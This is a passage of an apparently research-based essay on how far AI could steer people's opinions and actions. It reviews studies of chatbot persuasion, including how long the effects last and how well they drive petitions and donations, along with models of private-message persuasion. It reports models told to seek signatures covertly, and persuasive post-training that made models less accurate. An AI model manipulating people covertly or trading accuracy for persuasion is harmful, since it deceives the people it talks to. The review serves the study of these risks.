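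Those six outcomes weren't unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), training up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, household income and whether the parents were married. If the errors follow a bell curve, a score of 0.03 corresponds to about 0.02 bits of information and a score of 0.23 to about 0.19, both less than the 0.278 bits in the example.

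The survey covered only a few thousand families, and Cantrell's team didn't test the newest methods. A Dutch contest, described in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), had far more data. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some trained their models on 4 million people, using government records on the whole population, while others had survey answers from about a thousand.

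The best model based on government records identified 64% of the people who went on to have a child, but 45% of the people it flagged did not have one. The best survey model identified 66%, and only 9% of those it flagged did not have a child. Births were more common in the survey sample, which made prediction easier, but the survey model also predicted better when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. A language model fine-tuned on written versions of people's life histories did slightly worse than an older method based on decision trees.

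The survey had an advantage because it asked people whether they planned to have children, and the survey models became much worse without that question. A simple model using only people's stated intentions beat 62% of the models that researchers submitted. People who tell an assistant their plans may therefore give it more useful information for steering them than a company could get from decades of their records.

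More data wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Sivak and colleagues simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. They estimated that chance alone would limit even an ideal model to a score between 0.86 and 0.96 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The best survey model scored 0.76, so there was room for improvement.

Predicting someone's life years ahead is harder than what a persuader has to do. A chatbot needs to predict only how someone will react to its next message, and it gets the reaction within seconds. If one argument fails, it can try another. Poor long-range prediction is therefore stronger evidence against AI being able to plan a whole population's future than against it being able to steer people step by step. In short conversations, the measured gains from knowing more about the listener have so far been small.

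### When people influence each other

People who change their minds may change their friends' minds too. If each person who is persuaded goes on to persuade r others on average, and r is below 1, the total effect is:

people persuaded in the end = people persuaded directly ÷ (1 − r)

If each person who is influenced goes on to influence r others on average, the total effect is twice the direct effect when r is 0.5 and ten times the direct effect when r is 0.9. When r is above 1, the idea can keep spreading until there are no new people left to reach. An experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US elections suggests that the indirect effect can be large. Robert Bond and his colleagues estimated that a message encouraging people to vote, which showed them friends who had already voted, brought about 60,000 extra people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends.

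Amplification also makes the result less predictable. Suppose the number of people each person persuades varies at random, with an average of 0.9. Persuading one person then leads to ten converts on average, but the typical variation is 30, because most chains end quickly and a few grow very long. If a campaign starts 10,000 chains, the variation falls to about 3% of the total, provided the chains are independent. When everybody watches the same news or the same popularity chart, one early accident can affect every chain.

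The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested this in the Music Lab experiments, published in 2006. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they could also see how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences between them came from chance and from people copying each other.

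When listeners could see the counts, popular songs became more popular, but it was harder to predict which songs would be popular. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who couldn't see the counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song of middling quality came first in one world and 40th in another. A persuader who knew each listener's taste perfectly still could not have predicted which of the middling songs would succeed.

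Someone who controls the popularity counts has more power. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the chart so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity partly came true. But the very best songs recovered over time, and people downloaded less music overall. Faking popularity may work best for steering people among options they like about equally, and it can make the system less attractive to use. A persuader could also watch for whatever is already rising and support it, but that doesn't help if it needs a particular candidate to win.

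### One message for all, or one for each

A chatbot can privately tell each person something different, while broadcasters and newspapers send everybody the same message. Economic theory suggests that this could be a considerable advantage.

Take the prosecutor from the model of Bayesian persuasion, who could get at most 60 convictions out of 100 defendants when only 30 were guilty. Now let three such judges decide by majority. If the prosecutor has to show them all the same report, they always agree and the limit is still 60. If he can report to each judge privately, he can get 75:

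- For the 30 guilty defendants, he sends all three judges an incriminating report.
- For 45 of the 70 innocent defendants, he sends incriminating reports to two judges, choosing a different pair each time, and clears the defendant in his report to the third.
- For the other 25, he sends all three judges reports that clear the defendant.

Each judge sees 60 incriminating reports, of which half concern innocent people, so each is just willing to convict. No individual judge votes to convict more often than before. The prosecutor gains by seeking only the two votes needed to convict an innocent person. With 101 judges, he could get 89 convictions.

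In *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2017), Shaddin Dughmi and Haifeng Xu studied problems like this, where each listener's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. They proved that private messages can achieve many times as much as a public one, and that the gap can grow with the number of listeners. Private messages can also be easier to design. If the persuader wants as many people as possible to act, it can solve a separate problem for each listener. With a public message, any change to win over one listener also affects the others. Dughmi and Xu showed that even getting within a fixed factor of the best public message is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problem of choosing which facts to report.

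The advantage depends on people not sharing what they are told. If the three judges pooled their reports, they would see that a guilty defendant always produces three incriminating ones, and would convict only the guilty. Voters pool their evidence less carefully, but they do forward messages and screenshots. In the example with two types of people, suppose 30% of the population decide based on a message meant for a randomly chosen type. Support then falls from 80% to 71%, and the campaign removes less than half as much uncertainty as before. Leaks would weaken the campaign less if people mostly shared messages with friends of their own type.

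### Where the comparison with machines fails

Control theory measures how certain an outcome is, regardless of whether the controller wanted it. A campaign that got everybody's type wrong would turn the whole population against it, and by this measure it would have removed all the uncertainty. Girolami and colleagues point out that measuring control by entropy can't distinguish one definite end state from another, and suggest measuring how far the result is from the goal instead.

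Touchette and Lloyd also assume that the controller has a fixed set of actions. Unlike a room controlled by a thermostat, people may notice that a message flatters them and start to distrust the sender, so an action that worked last month may not work today. The theorem would still apply to whatever actions remained, but the persuader would have to keep finding out what they do. Touchette and Lloyd left for future work systems with many interacting parts, such as a population whose members talk to each other.

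The comparison can also make a population look harder to steer than it is. Controlling every vote in a two-candidate election with 30 million voters might take up to 30 million bits, but specifying the winner takes only one. As *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) explains, controlling a system as a whole doesn't require responding to every small difference among its parts.

Suppose an election among 30 million voters would otherwise be tied, and a single untargeted message makes each voter 51% likely to choose the persuader's candidate. The message removes only about 0.0003 bits of uncertainty per voter, so the persuader still has almost no idea how any particular person will vote. But the candidate's expected lead is about 600,000 votes. If people decide independently, chance typically shifts that lead by only about 5,500 votes, so the candidate is practically certain to win.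 The result becomes uncertain again if a scandal or a rival's campaign can move many voters at once, because their individual differences then no longer cancel out.

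## How persuasive can a conversation with AI become?

A small change in every voter's views can decide a tied election, so it matters how much a single conversation can change them. In recent experiments, one conversation with a good AI model has moved people's views on political issues by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and AI has out-persuaded champion debaters. Making models larger adds little persuasive power. AI's advantage over people seems to come mainly from how much information it can write in a few minutes, and readers may soon be unable to keep up. The experiments measured paid participants' opinions just after a conversation, and most of the effect fades within months.

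### Size, training and personal information

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, and talking with the same model moved people about 3 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but that study was smaller and could easily have missed a difference of 3 points.

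The British experiments also varied several things that might make a model more persuasive:

| What changed | Points gained | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.63 | 9.8 |
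| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Size is a slow route to greater persuasiveness. Gaining another 10 points from size alone would take:

10 ÷ 1.59 = 6.3 tenfold increases

That is about two million times the computation that went into the best models of early 2025. If the largest training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as quarterly sales of AI computing power, reaching that level would take 16 years. This is a rough estimate, because the gain per tenfold increase in computation could plausibly be from 1.07 to 2.13 points, so between five and nine tenfold increases would be needed. The models in the experiments spanned fewer than five tenfold increases. Among the models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the team found no reliable effect of size.

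Model size makes even less difference to the persuasiveness of single messages. An older experiment led by Kobi Hackenburg compared messages from 24 models, the most advanced of which were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, and found that persuasiveness levelled off as the models grew. Size may matter more in conversation, perhaps because the model also has to answer whatever the other person says.

Post-training made a bigger difference than model size. OpenAI's August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the newer one shifted people's views by 3.5 points more. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

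Hackenburg's team tried training models to persuade. In one method, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no significant difference. In another, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener, picked the best. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to offer much choice.

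Nobody has settled which kind of training works best. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read single messages. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments helped, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing, which is the reverse of the earlier study's result. Both teams used models with 8 billion parameters, which a small group can download and train. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore do little to stop somebody from building a persuasive model.

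Personal information made the models little more persuasive. Some models saw the listener's initial rating and a short explanation of it, and others also had nine facts, such as age and party, but no method added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) likewise found in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than untailored ones. By contrast, Dalmiere and colleagues describe a debate experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% better odds of persuading people than human debaters without it. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal information, because the persuader also differed.

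If tailoring a message to each person makes it little more persuasive, people probably respond to much the same arguments. That would make it easier to persuade a whole population, because one message could work on nearly everyone.

Finally, the team estimated how persuasive a model could be with the best combination of everything they had tried. They used part of their data to choose the most persuasive combinations and the rest to measure their effect. The estimated effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed beforehand.

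### Firm opinions and loose ones

People may not have thought very hard about many of the 707 issues, so elections are a tougher test. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one side, and the researchers compared participants whose chatbots had argued for opposite sides.

| Vote | People in the analysis | Gap between opposing chatbots (0 to 100 scale) |
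|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 |
| Legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts (people without extreme views) | 193 | 22.7 |

These gaps are larger than the effect of either chatbot alone. If the two opposing chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, each Canadian one moved people about 5 points and each American one about 1.5. The gaps therefore aren't comparable with the British figures, which measure the effect of a persuasive conversation relative to a control group.

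Still, the votes differed sharply. Most Americans had known about Donald Trump for years and had little to learn about him from a chatbot, whereas few people in Massachusetts had probably spent much time on the regulation of psychedelic drugs. Even people with strong views on the Massachusetts measure could be swayed. Strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable to it than a control group, and strong supporters ended up 5.6 points less favourable.

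The Canadian conversations also changed how people said they would vote. The chatbot arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share planning to vote for him by about 7 percentage points, and the one arguing for Mark Carney raised his share by 5. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 percentage point.

In the published peer review, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the journal's referees were less impressed by the American result. One pointed out that a supporter whose rating drops from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Another thought it might be an overreach to expect a shift of 2 or 3 points to influence a national election full of competing messages. Both are fair points about an average, but the few people who do switch can decide a close election.

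### Facts, true and false

A person who knows little about an issue can learn a lot in ten minutes, and providing facts was the best strategy in the British experiments. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's own experiences and listens without judging.

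Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions, and 75% among the models that companies had post-trained.

Correlations like these can mislead, but in the election experiments, Lin's team randomly told some chatbots not to use facts. This cut the gap between opposing chatbots from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Stopping a Polish chatbot from personalising its arguments made no significant difference.

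But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) raises the objection that forbidding a model to mention facts may just make it worse at conversation. The researchers tested seven models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025, using the same fact-heavy instructions as Hackenburg's team. The instructions made no difference on average, but they raised the share of people whom Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded from about 17% to 20% and cut the share for GPT-5 from 20% to 11%.

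GPT-5 was most persuasive without special instructions, and those conversations often ended with a call to action, such as signing a petition or phoning a representative. Across all the conversations in the second experiment, calls to action were associated with much larger shifts in opinion, while named sources and numbers were not. The causation could be reversed, since a model may suggest a petition only to someone who already sounds convinced. Even so, the result means that using many facts is a good strategy in general, but not in every case. A model may also have already been using many facts without being told to.

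Models were less accurate when they made more claims. Overall, 81% of the claims in the British experiments were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the fact-heavy instructions, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The post-training that made this version more persuasive than its predecessor also made it about 13 percentage points less accurate. Among models the researchers post-trained identically, larger ones were more accurate, so models don't inevitably become less accurate as they advance.

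Falsehoods don't seem to make AI more persuasive. When the team told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of having to produce so many claims so quickly. If that's right, an honest AI could persuade just as well, provided it could find enough relevant facts. Vargiu and Nai note one way this could favour some causes over others. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stay factual.

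### AI against expert persuaders

Measuring AI's average effect against a control group doesn't show whether a talented person could persuade as well. To test this, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations had a median length of six exchanges and 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

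The weakest human persuaders were ordinary people recruited online. The next group was about the top tenth of the 1,154 people who competed in a four-round tournament. The third group was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the proposals that everyone argued about, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The last group was professional canvassers, who raise money for charities by talking to strangers. Half had held about 10,000 such conversations or more.

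| Persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved people by about 12.9 points on average. The best human, a debater, managed an estimated 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. Within each group, people differed very little in persuasiveness once the researchers had allowed for chance. This bears on the argument that AI could combine the gifts of the most charismatic human persuaders, because none of the 294 people in these experiments, who included world champions, stood out as especially gifted. However, charisma may depend on a voice, a face or a crowd, which these persuaders could not use.

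Relying too much on argument does not seem to explain why the humans were less persuasive than AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or good listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI led by 6 points.

The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three debaters came back and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by about 1 point, to 9.7, but the rise may have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

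### An AI slowed to human speed

Coaching didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI's speed and message length did. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in less than a second. The team therefore tested a version that had to wait an average of 92 seconds and write messages about as long as the debaters'. The models were bad at hitting an exact length, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the messages averaged 55 words.

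With this handicap, the AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7. People stayed for about as many exchanges with the slowed AI as before (6.4 against 6.5), so early departures don't explain the drop. But the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37.

People's ratings of the slowed AI fit this explanation. They rated its arguments almost 12 points weaker than the full-speed version's and thought they had learned almost 12 points less. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much. They also found it more human. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, being an AI gave no further advantage.

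Throughput, the rate at which a persuader delivers content, therefore looks like the main source of AI's lead in text. But the handicap changed both length and speed, so the long waits could have caused some of the loss. A fast, long reply may also leave people less time to think of objections. And persuasion depends on more than the number of claims, because the coached debaters matched the slowed AI with far fewer, so they persuaded people more per claim. Their 54% rise amounted to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they went from about three to about four and a half per conversation, compared with the AI's 12.

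### How soon would reading speed matter?

An AI that persuades by writing more can improve only while people can still read what it writes. At about 240 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes 73 seconds to read, so reading six of them fills half of the median conversation and leaves the other half for thinking and typing. People couldn't read ten times as much in the same time, even though an AI could easily write it. The advantage from writing more may therefore be close to its maximum in short text conversations. This is an inference from the numbers, and the experiment didn't test it.

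Rough arithmetic shows how quickly the returns would shrink. The relationship between claims and persuasion is closer to a curve than a straight line, so that each doubling of claims adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. The full-speed AI used about 50 words per claim. If the same pattern continued, which is a large assumption, more claims would have these effects:

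| Claims in the conversation | Points gained over current AI | Time to read the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 8 minutes |
| 74 | 2.6 | 15 minutes |
| 148 | 5.2 | 31 minutes |
| 540 | 10 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

The slowed AI needed only about 30 words per claim, so a more concise writer could cut the last figure to just over an hour. Few people would read political argument for that long, and 540 claims might well bore them or make them suspicious.

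A persuader could get round this limit in several ways, and the most obvious is to choose better claims. Whether this would work depends on why more claims persuade more people, which is still unclear from the experiments. Each claim may add a little. Or most claims may do nothing, and a longer list may only raise the chance of including the one that matters to the listener. In that case, an AI that could identify that claim would need only a sentence. The poor results of personalisation suggest that models couldn't do this in 2025, at least from a few facts about a person. An assistant that someone had used for years would have much more information about them.

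People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. If so, someone who skims might be as impressed as someone who reads every word, and reading speed would set no firm limit on persuasion. Some evidence suggests that people don't examine the claims closely. In the expert comparison, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and a persuader's error rate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had made things up.

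Listening is slower than reading, but people can listen while driving or cooking, and a voice may persuade in ways that text can't. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested spoken conversations with an AI, measuring opinions on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). When the AI argued for "not far enough", opinions moved 0.96 points further in that direction than in a control group, or about a tenth of the scale. Arguing for "too far" moved them 0.38 points. These effects are real but no bigger than those of text. Hackenburg's team also cites studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and in which attentive listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

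A long relationship with an AI might change people's minds more. Somebody who read an assistant's words for ten minutes a day would read about 72,000 words in a month, about forty times as many as in one of these experiments. The AI could also spread its arguments over many conversations and raise each one when it was relevant. More importantly, all the persuaders in the expert comparison, human and AI, were strangers to the people they talked to. Friends can be unusually effective at persuading each other by text. If people came to trust an AI as much as a friend, it might need far fewer claims to persuade them, and its speed would matter much less.

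### Newer models and the room left to improve

Persuasion experiments take months, so their results lag behind the newest models. The British estimates of how much size and training add to persuasiveness come from models released by spring 2025. The expert comparison ended in May 2026 and used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers also run their own tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among the severe risks the company tracks, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it based its testing of that model on its manipulation research.

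Some evidence suggests that newer models persuade better. In their 2025 study, Chen, Kalla and their co-authors found that a chatbot built on Claude 3.5 did about as well as human campaigning. The models in their 2026 comparison did better. Talking with one raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of up to a minute. The conversations took longer than the video, which may explain part of the difference.

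Both experiments in the 2026 paper included Grok 4, so it can be used as a rough baseline for the other companies' progress. The table compares the share of people each model persuaded about the minimum wage with the share Grok 4 persuaded.

| Company | Lead over Grok 4 in August 2025 (percentage points) | Lead over Grok 4 in November 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
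| Google | 1.4 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 (GPT-5) |

All three companies' newer models did better against Grok, but each figure has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points. The experiments also differed. In August the models argued only against a higher minimum wage, while in November they argued against whatever the person believed. Chen and colleagues' results therefore only hint at progress and can't show how large it was.

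Other results suggest that progress has been slow. The models in the expert comparison averaged 12.9 points, less than the 15.9 that Hackenburg's team had estimated for the best setup a year earlier. The average includes weaker models, though, and the issues were different. The researchers also gave every model the fact-heavy instructions, which had made GPT-5 less persuasive in the other team's tests and may have done the same to GPT-5.4. Still, if persuasive ability were growing as fast as AI's ability to write software, the improvement would probably be obvious despite these differences.

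Part of the reason may be that AI has limited room to become more persuasive on issues like these. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various human groups. Some of them would have moved from opposition to support anyway, because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. Even an AI that won over every opponent would convert only about twice as many. By contrast, when the choice was between Trump and Harris, a conversation raised the share voting for the chatbot's candidate by only about 2 percentage points. A better persuader would have far more room to improve on choices like that, if those voters can be persuaded at all.

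## Do the changes last and lead to action?

More than half of the change in opinion after a conversation with AI disappears within a month, and about a seventh is left after ten months. A persuader who wants the change to last therefore has to keep talking to people, which takes more of their time. But an action, such as signing a petition minutes after a conversation, stands even if the person's opinion later changes back. AI is good at prompting small actions like this, but researchers haven't yet tested it on large or demanding ones.

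### How fast opinions drift back

One month after the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked people who had talked with GPT-4o for their opinions and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. Chen and colleagues went back to 3,412 people five weeks after their immigration experiment and found that the chatbot and the campaign video had both had a lasting effect, with no clear difference between them. David Rand, who worked on both the British study and the election experiments, told AFP, according to Vanguard, that it is comparatively rare in social science for effects to last even a month.

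Lin and colleagues report that 34% of the effect of their US election chatbots remained more than a month later, but their method can make an effect look more lasting than it is. They checked whether the people who moved furthest from their first rating during the conversation were still far from it at the follow-up. If someone's opinion never changes but they carelessly place their first rating 10 points too low, both later ratings will be 10 points higher, which looks like a lasting change. The team adjusted for people's first ratings, but this doesn't solve the problem. If nobody's opinion had changed and every rating contained a little random error, the method would still show about half of the effect lasting.

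Comparing the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up avoids this and puts the remaining effect at 26%, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an even faster loss. In a test of spoken conversations about party preferences, the effect was 0.8% one week later.

The longest follow-up comes from the comparison of AI with expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 of the roughly 4,000 people who had discussed policy proposals, a median of ten months after the discussions.

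| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (points) | Effect at the follow-up (points) | Plausible range at the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, but the ranges are too wide to show that AI's effects last longer. The follow-up also showed no sign that AI's effects fade faster. There was some reason to expect that they would, because AI's long, fast messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much thought tend to fade sooner. The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

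Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why, and then had GPT-4 Turbo answer their reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. *Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern because the team had screened participants inconsistently and its public dataset contained errors. The researchers say their findings survive a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The experiment with the two-month follow-up has 748 participants in the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026.

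Later experiments have reproduced the immediate effect. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found the effect even when people thought they were talking to a human. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, found it in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. They also changed features of the conversation one at a time. Shortening the AI's replies, calling the exchange a debate or replacing it with a single tailored message made little difference, but telling the AI not to use facts and arguments greatly weakened the effect.

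This suggests why such changes might last. Someone who learns that a suspicious photograph has an innocent explanation may have no reason to find it suspicious again, whereas someone persuaded to support a tax will keep hearing from its opponents.

### What it costs to keep an opinion in place

Suppose each conversation moves a person 10 points, and 40% of the effect is left after one month, 16% after two, and so on. Suppose also that repeated effects add up, so that every new conversation moves the person another 10 points from wherever they have drifted back to. After many conversations, the shift settles into a regular rise and fall:

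shift just after a conversation = 10 ÷ (1 − share of the effect left when the next one starts)

The table assumes that each conversation takes nine minutes, the average in the British experiments.

| One conversation every | Shift just before each conversation (points) | Shift just after it (points) | Time per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0 | 10 | 9 minutes |
| Three months | 0.7 | 10.7 | 36 minutes |
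| Month | 6.7 | 16.7 | 1.8 hours |
| Week | 42 | 52 | 7.8 hours |

The weekly figures are hard to believe, and they depend heavily on the assumption that effects add up. People who have heard the arguments before may not move another 10 points, and nobody can move past the end of the scale. If each conversation only restored the original 10 points, weekly conversations would keep the shift between 8 and 10 points, while monthly ones would let it fall to 4 points before the next conversation.

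Assuming a steady rate of decay is also too simple. At 40% a month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but AI's effect in the expert comparison was still 1.9 points by then. Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then slowly, although these figures come from different experiments. Ten conversations would leave a lasting shift of about 19 points if the durable part of each effect added up, but only about 2 if each conversation renewed the same durable part.

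How far AI could shift a population depends heavily on which of these is closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future work. Their participants could return for several sessions, but each session within a study covered a different issue.

In a country of 60 million people, generating the AI's side of a monthly conversation with everyone would cost at most about $3 million a month, so computing power wouldn't prevent it. But the conversations would take 9 million hours of people's time each month, and people would have to agree to each one. If one person in ten accepted each monthly invitation, and everyone decided afresh each time, the average person would have only 1.2 conversations a year. By the table's figures, that is too few to maintain any shift between conversations.

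A persuader with a deadline can avoid most of this decay. If 40% of an effect is left after a month, one conversation on the day before an election is worth two and a half conversations a month earlier. An AI could talk to every willing person in a country on that last day, which human canvassers can't do.

### Signatures

A persuader who gets someone to act immediately may not need the change of opinion to last. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models talk with people for an average of seven minutes about real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the models to get a signature without revealing that they were trying to persuade. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted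 with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also donated about 8 pence more of a study bonus that ranged from 50 pence to £4. The effect was weaker on a task that took more effort, in which participants could click up to 100 times to earn money for the cause. The conversations added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

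The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because so few versions were compared, and the true correlation in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. A test of which AI changes opinions best may therefore not identify the one that is best at getting people to act, although each person's opinions and actions could still be related.

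Other results from the same experiments make it more likely that opinions and actions respond to different things. Versions that people said they learned more from changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but didn't collect more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures.

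| Strategy in the second experiment | Rise in share signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 |
| Lead the person from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Let the model choose from all the strategies | 23.7 |

The time people need to read an AI's claims may therefore limit changes in opinion more than it limits action. A persuader might need dozens of claims to win over an opponent, but only a few sentences to get a sympathiser to do something they already think is worthwhile. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that, for small actions, getting people into the conversation may be harder than finding the right thing to say.

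The election chatbots also led some supporters to say they were more likely to vote, though less consistently. Before the US election, each chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting among its own candidate's supporters by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and had no clear effect on the other candidate's supporters. In Canada, neither chatbot clearly raised it among its own candidate's supporters, and in Poland only the one arguing for Rafał Trzaskowski did.

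### Donations

The team behind the expert comparison also tested whether AI could raise real money. People chatted for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The team instructed Claude to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

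Compared with a control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave about 13 pence more on average.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision. The charity kept the first donations, but it would probably have to persuade people again to get more. A fundraiser could avoid this by asking for a monthly payment that continues until the donor cancels it. A brief change of mind might then bring in money for years, but the experiment didn't test this.

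### Votes, large sums and dangerous acts

All these actions required very little of people. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. In the experiment, people could donate at most £1, which the researchers had just given them.

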